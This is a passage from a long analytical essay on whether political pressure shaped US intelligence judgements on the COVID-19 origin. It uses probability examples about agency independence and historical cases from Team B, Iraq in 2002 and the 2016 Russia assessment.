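U.S. Right to Know reported that the analysts placed "equal weight" on three scenarios: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. If equal weight means equal probability, the chance of a laboratory origin was two in three, but this figure depends on how the analysts divided up the possibilities. It would have been 50 per cent if they had treated laboratory escape as one scenario, or if they had kept both laboratory scenarios and split natural emergence into infection at a market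 and infection on a farm. The phrase may have meant only that all three scenarios deserved equal attention.

The four conditions are weak evidence of a leak for anyone who already knew about the Wuhan Institute of Virology's research, because the institute would have been doing this kind of work whether or not a leak happened. The paper shows that some government scientists took a laboratory origin seriously from the start. But it dates from Trump's first term, when the president was already blaming China, so it is less useful for ruling out political influence than the judgements made under Biden.

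### The German estimate

The highest published figure comes from the BND. In March 2025 the German newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that in 2020 the service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 per cent. *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap* (Jones, 2025) reports that the service based this estimate on public material and on documents from an intelligence operation codenamed Saaremaa, some of which came from the Wuhan institute. The documents pointed to breaches of safety rules and to "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities such as spreading more easily.

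BBC's *German spy agency 'believed Covid likely started in lab'* gives the range as 80 to 90 per cent. A Bundestag paper, Jones and DocCheck give 80 to 95, so the higher limit is probably right, although all of them seem to rely on the same two newspapers. The 80 to 95 range is also exactly the band for "very likely" on the US scale, so it may be a phrase converted into numbers rather than the result of a calculation.

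The BND's estimate is good evidence that analysts could favour a laboratory origin without pressure from Trump's appointees. Chancellor Angela Merkel's office commissioned the work and did not publish it, though she has rejected the accusation of a cover-up. After the change of government in 2021, the service's head reportedly briefed her successor, Olaf Scholz, who did not publish it either. The two governments were led by different parties, and neither showed eagerness to use the estimate.

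The quality of the estimate is less clear. Nobody has published a confidence level, and the BBC reported that the service had no definitive proof. Late in 2024 the German government asked outside scientists, reportedly including the virologist Christian Drosten, to check the findings. Vienna.at's *German Federal Intelligence Service Believes in Laboratory Accident in China*, citing the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, reported that the researchers saw many indications of a laboratory origin but were not all equally convinced. Drosten said that most experts still considered an animal origin more likely.

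The BBC reported that the BND also passed its findings to the CIA in the autumn of 2024. According to Erdman, CIA managers told their analysts that November to choose an origin. Nobody has shown that one led to the other, and officials said the CIA's judgement was not based on new intelligence. Either the CIA already had the German material, or the officials did not count an ally's four-year-old findings as new. The CIA may have read the German case before reaching its own judgement, so the two judgements may not be independent.

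### Scientists without access to secrets

In early 2021 a joint team from the WHO and China spent 12 days in Wuhan and called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". Critics objected that the team's report, which ran to several hundred pages, gave the idea only a few. The WHO then set up a standing advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, which reported on 27 June 2025. The group concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus came to people from an animal, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information needed to investigate one.

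In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research organisation, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts. On average, they put the chance of a natural origin at 77 per cent and the chance of a research-related accident at 21 per cent. About a fifth thought an accident was the more likely explanation.

The scientists' judgements are only a limited check on the CIA's, because most of the scientists cannot see secret evidence such as intercepted messages or informants' reports. Their answers do suggest that the public evidence had not generally moved scientists towards a laboratory origin by 2024, and the WHO group's report suggests the same for 2025. The CIA's analysts may have based their preference partly on the scientific literature, but many specialists read that literature differently.

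The survey's 21 per cent and the BND's 80 to 95 per cent are far apart for estimates of the same event. Part of the gap may come from secret evidence, and part from what each group already believed, since virologists know how often viruses jump from animals and intelligence officers know how often governments hide accidents.

### Why counting agencies misleads

By the January 2025 count, five US bodies favoured a natural origin and three a laboratory origin. These judgements should not be counted like votes, because a third agency joining the laboratory side strengthens that case only to the extent that its judgement rests on new information.

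Suppose a reader starts by giving a laboratory origin a probability of 50 per cent, which is odds of 1:1. A finding that is twice as probable if the virus came from a laboratory as if it did not doubles the odds to 2:1, or 67 per cent. A second, independent finding of the same strength doubles them again to 4:1, or 80 per cent. If a second agency has only read the first agency's evidence and agreed with it, the odds stay at 2:1, or 67 per cent.

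Suppose that each of two agencies would favour a laboratory origin 60 per cent of the time if it were true, and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio for one agency's judgement is 60/30, or 2. The combined strength of both judgements depends on how much evidence the agencies share.

| How the second agency judges | Chance that both favour a laboratory if it is the true origin | Chance that both do if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 50% |
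|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own, separate evidence | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 4 | 80% |
| Half the time on the first agency's evidence, half the time on its own | 48% | 19.5% | About 2.5 | 71% |
| Always on the first agency's evidence | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |

The American agencies are probably much closer to the bottom row than to the top. ODNI repeated in 2023 that they differed mainly in how they weighed the material, and an official told ProPublica that they agreed on the underlying facts in that year's report. The Livermore paper used information from the CIA, and Livermore belongs to the Energy Department, so the paper, the CIA and the Energy Department are not independent sources either.

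They also shared advisers, including, by Erdman's account, the scientists on Fauci's list. U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* similarly points out that ODNI issued its April 2020 statement that the virus was natural and not engineered after briefings by virologists close to the Wuhan institute. The group campaigns on this issue, and a briefing does not prove influence. Still, shared advisers make agreement on the natural side weaker evidence, just as shared reporting does on the laboratory side.

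The result of a head count also depends on which bodies are counted. Suppose, unrealistically, that every body is independent and that, starting from even odds, each judgement doubles the odds in the direction it favours. Three judgements for a laboratory origin and five against give odds of 1:4, or a 20 per cent chance. The National Intelligence Council draws on the agencies' own work, so there is a case for leaving it out, which gives three against four, or 33 per cent. Keeping the council and adding the BND and, generously, Livermore to the laboratory side gives five against five, or 50 per cent, though none of these figures deserves much trust.

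The agencies' reasons are more informative than the number of agencies on each side. ODNI's 2023 report defines diagnostic information as information that allows analysts to distinguish between the hypotheses. Several researchers at the Wuhan institute fell ill in the autumn of 2019, but the agencies judged that this was not diagnostic. It "neither supports nor refutes either hypothesis", because many illnesses could have caused the symptoms and some of the symptoms did not fit COVID-19. A reader who accepts that judgement should not change their view even if ten agencies cited the researchers' illnesses. The Energy Department and the FBI had different reasons for favouring a laboratory origin. If those reasons rest on different evidence, the two agencies' agreement is stronger evidence than the FBI's view alone, but ODNI has not published the reasons.

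### How much the comparison can bear

Analysts in several places preferred a laboratory origin before Ratcliffe could have influenced them. This is fairly good evidence that his arrival is not needed to explain why the CIA's analysts did too. The comparison does little to explain why CIA managers asked their analysts for a choice in late 2024.

The comparison can also mislead when something affects all the bodies at once. In the school example, neighbouring schools may all have improved because the examiners became more lenient. Similarly, Congress passed the COVID-19 Origin Act unanimously in 2023, and lawmakers of both parties had been pressing all the agencies for answers. Such pressure could lead several undecided agencies to pick a side without new evidence or an order from a director.

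The other bodies have their own reasons to lean one way. The WHO needs China's cooperation. Virologists could lose funding and public trust if research had started the pandemic. Managers at an agency that has published a position may find it awkward to reverse, which might help explain why no body has openly abandoned either side since 2021. None of these bodies has specimens from the earliest patients, and even unanimous agreement among them would not make up for that missing evidence.

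Later positions add little to the test. ODNI's June 2026 release, which treated a leak as established, came from Gabbard's office under a president who held that view. In August, Hall (2026) reported in *After years of debate, former COVID response coordinator acknowledges pandemic source* that Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's pandemic response, now thinks the source was "probably a lab leak". Jha did not answer to the new director, so his change of view is more interesting than a statement from within the administration. But this is one person's opinion, and it probably draws on much of the same public material.

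Measuring how much the agencies' evidence overlaps would require their source lists. A cover letter from ODNI (2026) names seven agencies that withheld parts of the January 2025 memo or of one from October 2023. ODNI says it cannot release more. Erdman, who has since retired from the CIA, disputes this and says the intelligence reports he reviewed were still readable after redaction (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

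## How leaders and managers can move a judgement

If Erdman is right, the managers' order in late 2024 to choose an origin probably changed the CIA's official position. People at each stage of an assessment, from the first question to the published sentence, can change the result without new evidence, and some do so for good reasons.

| Stage | What can move | Trace an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
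| Question | The wording, the timing and the number of times somebody asks | Several reviews close together, or a question that echoes a law or a speech |
| Outside experts | Who receives an invitation, and who suggests the names | Reviewer lists, emails about suitability, reviewers' sources of funding |
| Drafting | Which office and which analysts write, and which agencies take part | Specialists who change jobs, or an agency missing from a joint paper |
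| Editing | The likelihood word, the confidence level, the order of the findings | Differences between drafts, a summary firmer than the text, formal complaints |
| No-call | Whether managers accept "we cannot tell" | An agency that takes or drops a position without new reporting |
| Dissent | Whether it appears in the main text, in a footnote or nowhere | "Most agencies" without a count, or a later leak about a quarrel |
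| Release | Which papers the public sees, how much of them, and when | A long gap before publication, or papers that all favour one side |

Most of these traces also have innocent explanations. Specialists often change jobs, and a paper may stay secret to protect an informant. Readers can use a trace to decide where to look, and several together are stronger evidence.

Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, gives an example of a loaded question from January 2025, when she was in charge of intelligence programmes at the White House's National Security Council. She passed on a question from Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, who asked whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The wording closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, so a "yes" would have had immediate legal value. A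 loaded question can tilt an answer, but in this case the National Intelligence Council (NIC) answered "no".

A manager can move a judgement more by repeating a question than by wording it to favour an answer. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two agencies, that a review favours a laboratory origin 60 per cent of the time if that is the truth and 30 per cent if it is not, and that a manager orders up to three independent reviews, stopping at the first that favours a laboratory origin.

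| Policy | Chance of a favourable review if the laboratory is the origin | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Up to three, stopping at a favourable one | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% | 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% | About 1.4 | 59% |

Every analyst in this example is honest, yet the published judgement is worth much less than it seems. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because reviews by the same staff are not independent. Choosing which of several finished papers to release causes the same problem. Readers should therefore ask how many reviews there were and what the others concluded.

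An editor can most easily change the published likelihood term when the estimate is near the edge of a band, because a small change in the estimate then changes the word. The confidence level may be even easier to change, because its grades are undefined and an editor can change one without clearly breaking a rule.

Details missing from a released document can also be a clue to how it was handled. In July 2026 the White House published raw intelligence to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. Curlee found that one CIA note on China in the release had no date, serial number, authoring office or any of the usual wording on likelihood. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of them.

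### Pressure with and without orders

Political scientists disagree about how influence usually reaches analysts. In *Fixing the Facts*, Joshua Rovner argues that it tends to start outside the agencies, with a leader who has staked their credibility on a threat in order to sell a policy. *How does intelligence become politicized?*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that intelligence is valuable to such a leader because it appears objective and comes from secret sources. Once the leader has committed in public, a contrary assessment is embarrassing, so the leader has a motive to get it changed.

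The pressure can be *direct*, as when a leader demands a different conclusion or appoints managers who will supply it. It can also be *indirect*, as when a leader gives no order but makes the desired answer plain through repeated requests, the choice of questions and decisions about who gets access. Curlee thinks direct pressure is the easiest to recognise and perhaps the rarest. Indirect pressure is probably the hardest to prove, because analysts who give way can tell themselves they were persuaded.

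Rovner's theory predicts that pressure will follow public commitments. Ratcliffe had publicly backed a laboratory origin in 2023, so the theory fits the quick release in January 2025 and the firmer wording of May 2026. It fits the November 2024 instruction less well, because neither Biden nor Burns had publicly backed either origin.

Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, puts less weight on what leaders do. Analysts learn what their leaders want without being told, from speeches, meetings and the way officials receive their papers. Because they work in a hierarchy, they also have reasons to please those leaders. A paper that makes a leader's task harder can bring its writers a cutting remark or lose them access, and a compliment from a senior official is one of the best things that can happen to an analyst. An agency also has limited goodwill with officials, and each unwelcome judgement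 uses some of it up, which makes the next one riskier. Pillar thinks crude arm-twisting is uncommon and often fails, because analysts know that any fair observer would take their side.

Leaders and managers often move a judgement by degree. Most questions analysts face are about how much or how fast, and an analyst can shade the answer without writing anything false. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, thought the atmosphere before the war discouraged critical work and encouraged too much certainty, though he did not think political pressure had produced the main judgement. If he was right, a reader should watch the confidence level and the caveats at least as closely as the conclusion.

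Pillar's account is plausible but difficult to test. If knowing a leader's wishes is enough to sway analysts, any judgement that pleases the leader looks suspect, and no document could prove that it wasn't influenced. Dates help a little, because CIA staff could have anticipated Ratcliffe's wishes once Trump had chosen him in November 2024, but not in 2022, when, by Erdman's count, most of the specialists already favoured a laboratory origin.

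### Pressure from below

Analysts and managers can also slant a judgement because of their own opinions, to frustrate a leader's policy. Pillar accepts this but thinks it happens less often than slanting to support policy. He argues that private opinions do not shape the working environment as official policy does, and that analysts who slanted their work would damage their professional self-respect. People who distrust the agencies will give his argument less weight because he spent his career as an intelligence officer.

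In 2021 an ombudsman concluded that CIA officials had played down intelligence on Chinese election interference because they opposed the president's policies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Pressure can also come from the middle of the hierarchy. When analysts at the US military's Central Command complained in 2015 about changes to their work, suspicion fell on senior officers in their own intelligence chain, as War on the Rocks reported, and nobody had shown that policymakers were involved.

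Resistance from below has different signs. Analysts may write slowly on a subject, ask for more proof than they would elsewhere, or choose "low confidence" where a neighbouring office with similar evidence chooses "moderate". The rewritten CIA draft of 2023 could be an example, if the managers acted on their own preferences. The rewrite could also have resulted from pressure from above or ordinary caution, and the published record does not show which of the three explains it.

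### What a director may ask

A director's job includes questioning analysts, who make mistakes and can settle into a shared view that nobody inside the office challenges. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider contrary information and to watch for the influence of their own earlier judgements. Policymakers are entitled to reach their own view, and Pillar calls this an obligation. He adds that analysts have no professional code for determining whether a policymaker disagrees with them honestly or to sell a policy.

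Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, has long distinguished steering analysis from distorting it. Managers may choose topics that matter to policymakers and present findings in a form busy officials will use, but they may not let a policy preference determine the finding. Curlee describes the same tension through two CIA veterans. Sherman Kent wanted analysts to keep their distance from policymakers, while Robert Gates, a later director, warned that nobody would read analysis that ignored policymakers' questions.

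The difference between questioning and dictating often lies in what happens after the analysts reply. Questions such as "Which of your assumptions matters most?" and "What would make you change your mind?" are open to any answer. A request to look again is also legitimate if the director would have made it had the analysts reached the opposite conclusion, and will accept the same answer a second time. Curlee writes that Joe Kent, then chief of staff to Gabbard, pressed the acting chair of the NIC, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment of Tren de Aragua. The word alone is weak evidence that Kent was dictating the answer. Collins held to the conclusion, and Gabbard had him walked out of the building.

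On Erdman's account, the CIA instruction of November 2024 falls between the two. Managers removed one permissible answer, the no-call, but left both origins open. ICD 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgements gives them some justification. But the instruction still required the agency to choose an origin, so a specialist who thought the evidence was balanced could have expressed that view only through the confidence level.

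A director who disagrees with the analysts can also say so in their own name. If Ratcliffe had done only this, readers could have weighed his opinion and the agency's judgement separately.

### The safeguards and their limits

The 2004 reform act requires ODNI to assign someone to ensure that finished intelligence is objective and "independent of political considerations", according to ODNI's page on analytic standards. ICD 203 makes this a rule for every agency and requires agency heads to ensure that their products comply, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so. It also has no procedure for withdrawing a finished paper, and a director of national intelligence can rewrite the directive.

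The analytic ombuds at ODNI can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry into suspected politicisation. ODNI requires the ombuds to work independently and hold no other post. However, ICD 203 does not give the ombuds the power to restore a conclusion that managers have removed, and the ombuds reports to a senior official whom the director can dismiss. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". That description fits any complaint about the director's own office, but not the many complaints about managers in other agencies.

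Inspectors general have stronger tools, because they can demand documents and interview witnesses. But they usually investigate after the event and can take a year or more to report. A president can also remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

Recorded dissent helps protect the minority view inside government, but the public may not see it, because an official can declassify the main finding and leave the dissent classified. According to Curlee, this happened before the Iraq war. Dissent also can't be recorded this way unless there is a joint paper.

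Congress can hold hearings, demand papers and refuse to confirm nominees, but it depends on the agencies for information. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Members of Congress also want particular answers. Pillar notes that those who supported the Iraq war justified their votes with a hastily written estimate that Congress had requested.

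Intelligence analysts cannot work without a security clearance, which is a permit to see secret material. The law allows some analysts who lose their clearance to appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore the panel's findings.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The following changes all came after the CIA finished its judgement on COVID-19, so they cannot have influenced it. They do affect how far a reader should trust agencies' later judgements.

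| Date | Change | Reason the administration gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officers who had spoken about Russian election interference | They had misused their standing for political ends |
| May 2025 | Gabbard dismissed the NIC's acting chair and vice chair | Politicising intelligence, and later also leaking |
| During 2025 | The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the NIC | None in public |
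| August 2025 | Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials | "Politicization or weaponization" of intelligence |
| August 2025 | Gabbard abolished the NIC's outside research council and its long-range forecasting group | Partisan bias |
| February 2026 | Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to withdraw or substantially revise 19 papers | Poor analysis and a lack of political independence |
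| June 2026 | Pulte dismissed at least 21 career staff from the NIC | ODNI was too large |

Curlee sees these measures as retaliation, which she treats as a separate form of politicisation because it targets the workforce rather than a single conclusion. She argues that analysts who watch colleagues lose their livelihoods learn what to avoid without being given an order. Curlee says the administration dismissed her from the National Security Council for being transgender, which gives her a personal stake. Most of the events she lists are on the public record, but their motive is disputed.

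Harry Hannah, one of the 37, writes in *Purged by Tweet* (2026) that after 41 years in intelligence he learned from a friend that he had lost his clearance. He says he received no warning, interview or specific allegation. This is one man's account, but an accusation without details is hard to answer, and colleagues cannot tell from it what conduct to avoid.

The administration says it is removing bias its predecessors introduced. In an August 2025 fact sheet, ODNI said the outside research council consisted of "politically appointed partisans" whom the previous NIC leadership had brought in late in 2024. It also accused "deep state" officials of using the forecasting group to push an agenda. The CIA (2026) said in February that the president's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of the agency's reports from the past decade and identified the 19, and that an internal review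 under Ratcliffe's deputy had reached the same conclusion.

Parts of this case have substance. Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, pointed out that the three withdrawn papers the CIA published date from 2015, 2020 and 2021, under the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. Their subjects were gay and transgender activists in the Middle East, shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic, and women in violent white extremism. Senator Cotton said he had been returning such papers for years because they contained no intelligence. Curlee herself accepts that Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 election assessment found real faults, including a rushed timetable.

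Other parts undermine it. ODNI said a draft of the forecasting group's *Global Trends* report broke professional standards to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". A forecast can contradict a president's priorities and still be sound, and ICD 203 bars analysts from shaping their work to suit those priorities. The explanations for the NIC dismissals also vary. The Washington Times (2026) reported that ODNI had accused the two officials of politicising intelligence, but the fact sheet says Gabbard removed them for leaking. Both may be true, though ODNI has published no evidence for either.

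Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, judges that abuses on the Trump side far outweigh lapses by intelligence staff. He also expects whichever party is out of power to stop believing the agencies' claim to be neutral. He worries most about the CIA, which, unlike nearly all the other agencies, has no parent policy department. Its analysts could therefore traditionally contradict policymakers without harming their careers, but he thinks they have lost that protection.

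There is little evidence on how analysts have responded. Two former officials and one serving official told Banco and Landay that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, but did not say on which subjects. The Reuters report also quotes Curlee, so it and her essay are not fully separate sources.

The break between the CIA and the NIC is better documented. Banco and Landay report that the CIA, the council's main author, stopped writing for it, that the council's output slowed, and that none of its assessments focused on the war with Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's process, and an ODNI official said production was close to its historical level. An intelligence official quoted in an updated version of the article said the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again in recent months.

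Gabbard left in June 2026, Pulte ran ODNI for about two months, and Clayton took over in August. Clayton has since resumed the briefings to Congress on election threats that Gabbard's office stopped in 2025. His effort to bring back staff has so far focused on people who had been on loan to ODNI and had returned to their home agencies (Lynch, 2026, *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*). *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Clayton also dismissed several officials and cancelled a plan to turn the office of the person who oversees the president's daily briefing into a private dining room.

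Clayton also closed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, calling its work wasteful. Critics of Gabbard's releases may welcome this, but it could also delay the release of the remaining COVID-19 records, including those that would show who asked the CIA's analysts to choose.

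## Cases in which judgements moved towards leaders' views

The CIA's records on COVID-19 may stay closed for years, but much fuller records exist for three earlier disputes, over Soviet nuclear forces in 1976, Iraq's weapons in 2002 and Russian interference in the 2016 election. In each, an American judgement moved closer to what powerful people already believed. The same questions apply to all three: how the judgement and its confidence level changed, what evidence was new, who pressed the analysts, what later inquiries found, and whether the judgement turned out to be right.

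### Team B and the Soviet threat, 1976

During the 1970s the agencies wrote a yearly estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war, which Senator Gary Hart thought could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. The Soviet Union had been adding missiles for a decade, and the estimates had lagged behind. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, the agencies first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the American number of missiles, then that they would not go far beyond it, and then that they would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. Both senators added separate views to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the main inquiry into the episode that followed.

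The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the White House, believed the agencies were still underrating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Gerald Ford for a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would review the agencies' data. With the unanimous backing of the agency chiefs, William Colby, then director of central intelligence, proposed that the board examine an estimate already under way before deciding. Hart credited him with halting the plan. The board examined the estimate, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then Ford had replaced Colby with George H. W. Bush, who agreed.

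The new director clearly made a difference, though the board also had a stronger case the second time because it brought a critique. The initiative formally came from the board, but most observers then and since have attributed the episode to the Ford administration, as Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE*.

Of the three B Teams, one studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Daniel Graham, the former DIA director, and Paul Wolfowitz, who became deputy defence secretary in 2001, among those present. Pipes and his colleagues acknowledged in their report that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts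 known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

Choosing members this way removes most of the value of their verdict as evidence. Suppose such a panel would report an aggressive Soviet strategy 95 per cent of the time if the Soviets had one, and 85 per cent of the time if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.1, so a reader who thought an aggressive strategy 50 per cent likely should raise that only to 53 per cent. The panel's arguments could still be good, but the reader would have to judge them one by one.

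Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that the exercise was meant to show whether the same data could support a different reading, which was a job for people who doubted the official one. Hart saw the exercise as "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. The committee found outside review legitimate and praised the two technical teams, but concluded that the third team's membership had predetermined its outcome. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents.

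The estimate changed less than popular accounts suggest. In December 1976 The New York Times published the claim that Team B had turned it "around 180 degrees", which the committee called incorrect. The agencies had begun work on the estimate before the B Teams existed, and both sides used the same data. Estimates at the time had no standard confidence levels that could have changed.

Wallop, who thought the estimates far too dovish, wrote that pessimistic dissenters had once been limited to "little footnotes" but could now set out their views in parallel text, a change he attributed to the pressure of events. He also noted that the 1976 estimate mentioned Soviet thinking about winning a war, but still measured both sides' forces by the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first.

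In January 1977 Bush forwarded a companion estimate on Soviet objectives. It set out two lines of argument, but the agency chiefs did not have to say which they held, so readers could not tell how many of them supported the more pessimistic one. In a cover note since published by the State Department, Bush explained that listing the agencies' differences would be more likely to hamper readers than help them.

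The committee did not try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union, and Wallop objected that nobody can rate an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. Later evidence indicates that both sides were wrong, Team B more so. In 1989 a CIA review found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Earlier estimates had been too low, so the agencies seem to have overcorrected. Team B can't have been the only cause of the overestimates, which began two years before it met.

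According to Anne Hessing Cahn's history of the affair, Team B expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. Team B's members also reasoned that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of tracking submarines might mean that the Soviets had already deployed one, an argument that no observation could count against.

Pavel Podvig used Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) to show that American estimates had greatly overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. He concluded that the Soviet Union had probably never tried to acquire the means for a disarming first strike. The Senate committee had found the exchange with outsiders most useful on certain technical subjects, including missile accuracy, so even a well-run debate can leave both sides wrong.

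### Iraq's weapons, 2002

By the summer of 2002 President George W. Bush's administration was arguing for war with Iraq. On 26 August Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Senators who expected to vote on the war then asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, and the agencies wrote one in under three weeks.

In late 2000 the agencies believed that Iraq kept some chemical agent and might have biological weapons, but they saw no sign that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In October 2002 they wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it had restarted the nuclear work. They attached a confidence level to each of the main points. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of inspectors, searched the country for more than a year and published its main report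 in 2004.

| Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High | No stockpiles, only some old shells from before 1991 |
| Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes | High | The nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Iraq had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range |
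| Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No weapon, and no organised effort to build one |
| When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would attack the United States or share them with al-Qaeda | Low | He had none to use or share |

The analysts were most confident in the judgements that turned out to be most wrong. These were about physical things that someone could in principle have inspected, but mostly no one had done so since United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The analysts had low confidence in their judgements about Saddam's intentions, which they had little means of assessing.

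The State Department's small intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. Its analysts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for artillery rockets, not for enriching uranium as the CIA believed, and they called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious. The Energy Department's experts agreed about the tubes but thought, on other grounds, that the programme had restarted. The bureau alone dissented from the main nuclear judgement, and it was right, but it shared the other agencies' mistake about chemical and biological weapons.

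Some of the evidence was new, including reports from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for biological weapons. American officers relied on his reports although they could not question him directly, and he later admitted making the story up. Satellites also photographed more trucks at suspected chemical sites, but a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found in 2005 that part of the apparent increase came from the satellites taking pictures more often.

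Both main American inquiries into pre-war intelligence on Iraq condemned the analysis but did not find that politicians had forced analysts to reach their conclusions. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major judgements were overstated or not supported by the underlying reporting. It found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts into changing them. The Robb-Silberman commission called the agencies "dead wrong" on almost everything. It reported that analysts universally denied having altered a judgement under political pressure, but accepted that they had worked in a climate that did little to encourage doubt. The commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

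Pillar, then the National Intelligence Council's officer for the Middle East, objected that the inquiries had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. That question would reveal only the crudest pressure. The CIA's ombudsman, who heard complaints of politicisation, told the Senate inquiry that officials had hammered analysts on Iraq harder than he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Democrats on the committee emphasised this, but the majority did not think it showed that any judgement had changed.

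Rovner's argument relies on timing. The agencies' language had been cautious for years but hardened in the late summer and autumn of 2002, just after the president and vice president had committed themselves in public. Most of the new reports had arrived earlier, so in his view they cannot explain the shift on their own.

Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, although nobody in Washington could threaten their analysts' careers. That suggests much of the error did not depend on American politics. Analysts everywhere remembered learning in 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought, and they were determined not to miss it again. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the services shared sources, including Curveball. As Jervis thought, pressure probably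 did more to remove the doubts than to create the belief. The inquiries could not have detected that by asking analysts whether they had changed their conclusions, because most had not.

In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that was based on the classified estimate but left out most of its doubts. Phrases such as "we judge" had been removed, as had the identity of the dissenting agencies. The 2004 Senate report criticised these changes for turning opinions into facts. Members of the public who read the paper just before Congress voted on the use of force could not tell from it that a State Department bureau disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme.

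In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for the prime minister, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". On 24 September the government published a dossier under the committee's authority. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

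Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the affair in 2004. He found that the dossier pushed the judgements to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them, and omitted the committee's warnings about how thin that intelligence was. Readers could easily have thought the information behind the dossier was fuller and firmer than it was. Its best-known claim was that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler thought the dossier should not have included this claim without explaining that the underlying report seemed to concern battlefield munitions, not missiles that could reach other countries.

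Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion, but he thought publishing the dossier in the committee's name was a mistake because it gave the dossier more authority than the intelligence could support. The public can receive a much firmer message even if the likelihood and confidence stated in the secret judgements do not change.

### Russia and the 2016 election

On 6 December 2016 President Obama told James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, to have the agencies report everything they knew about Russia's interference in the election, and to finish before he left office on 20 January. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, completed the classified assessment on 30 December. A public version came out on 6 January 2017.

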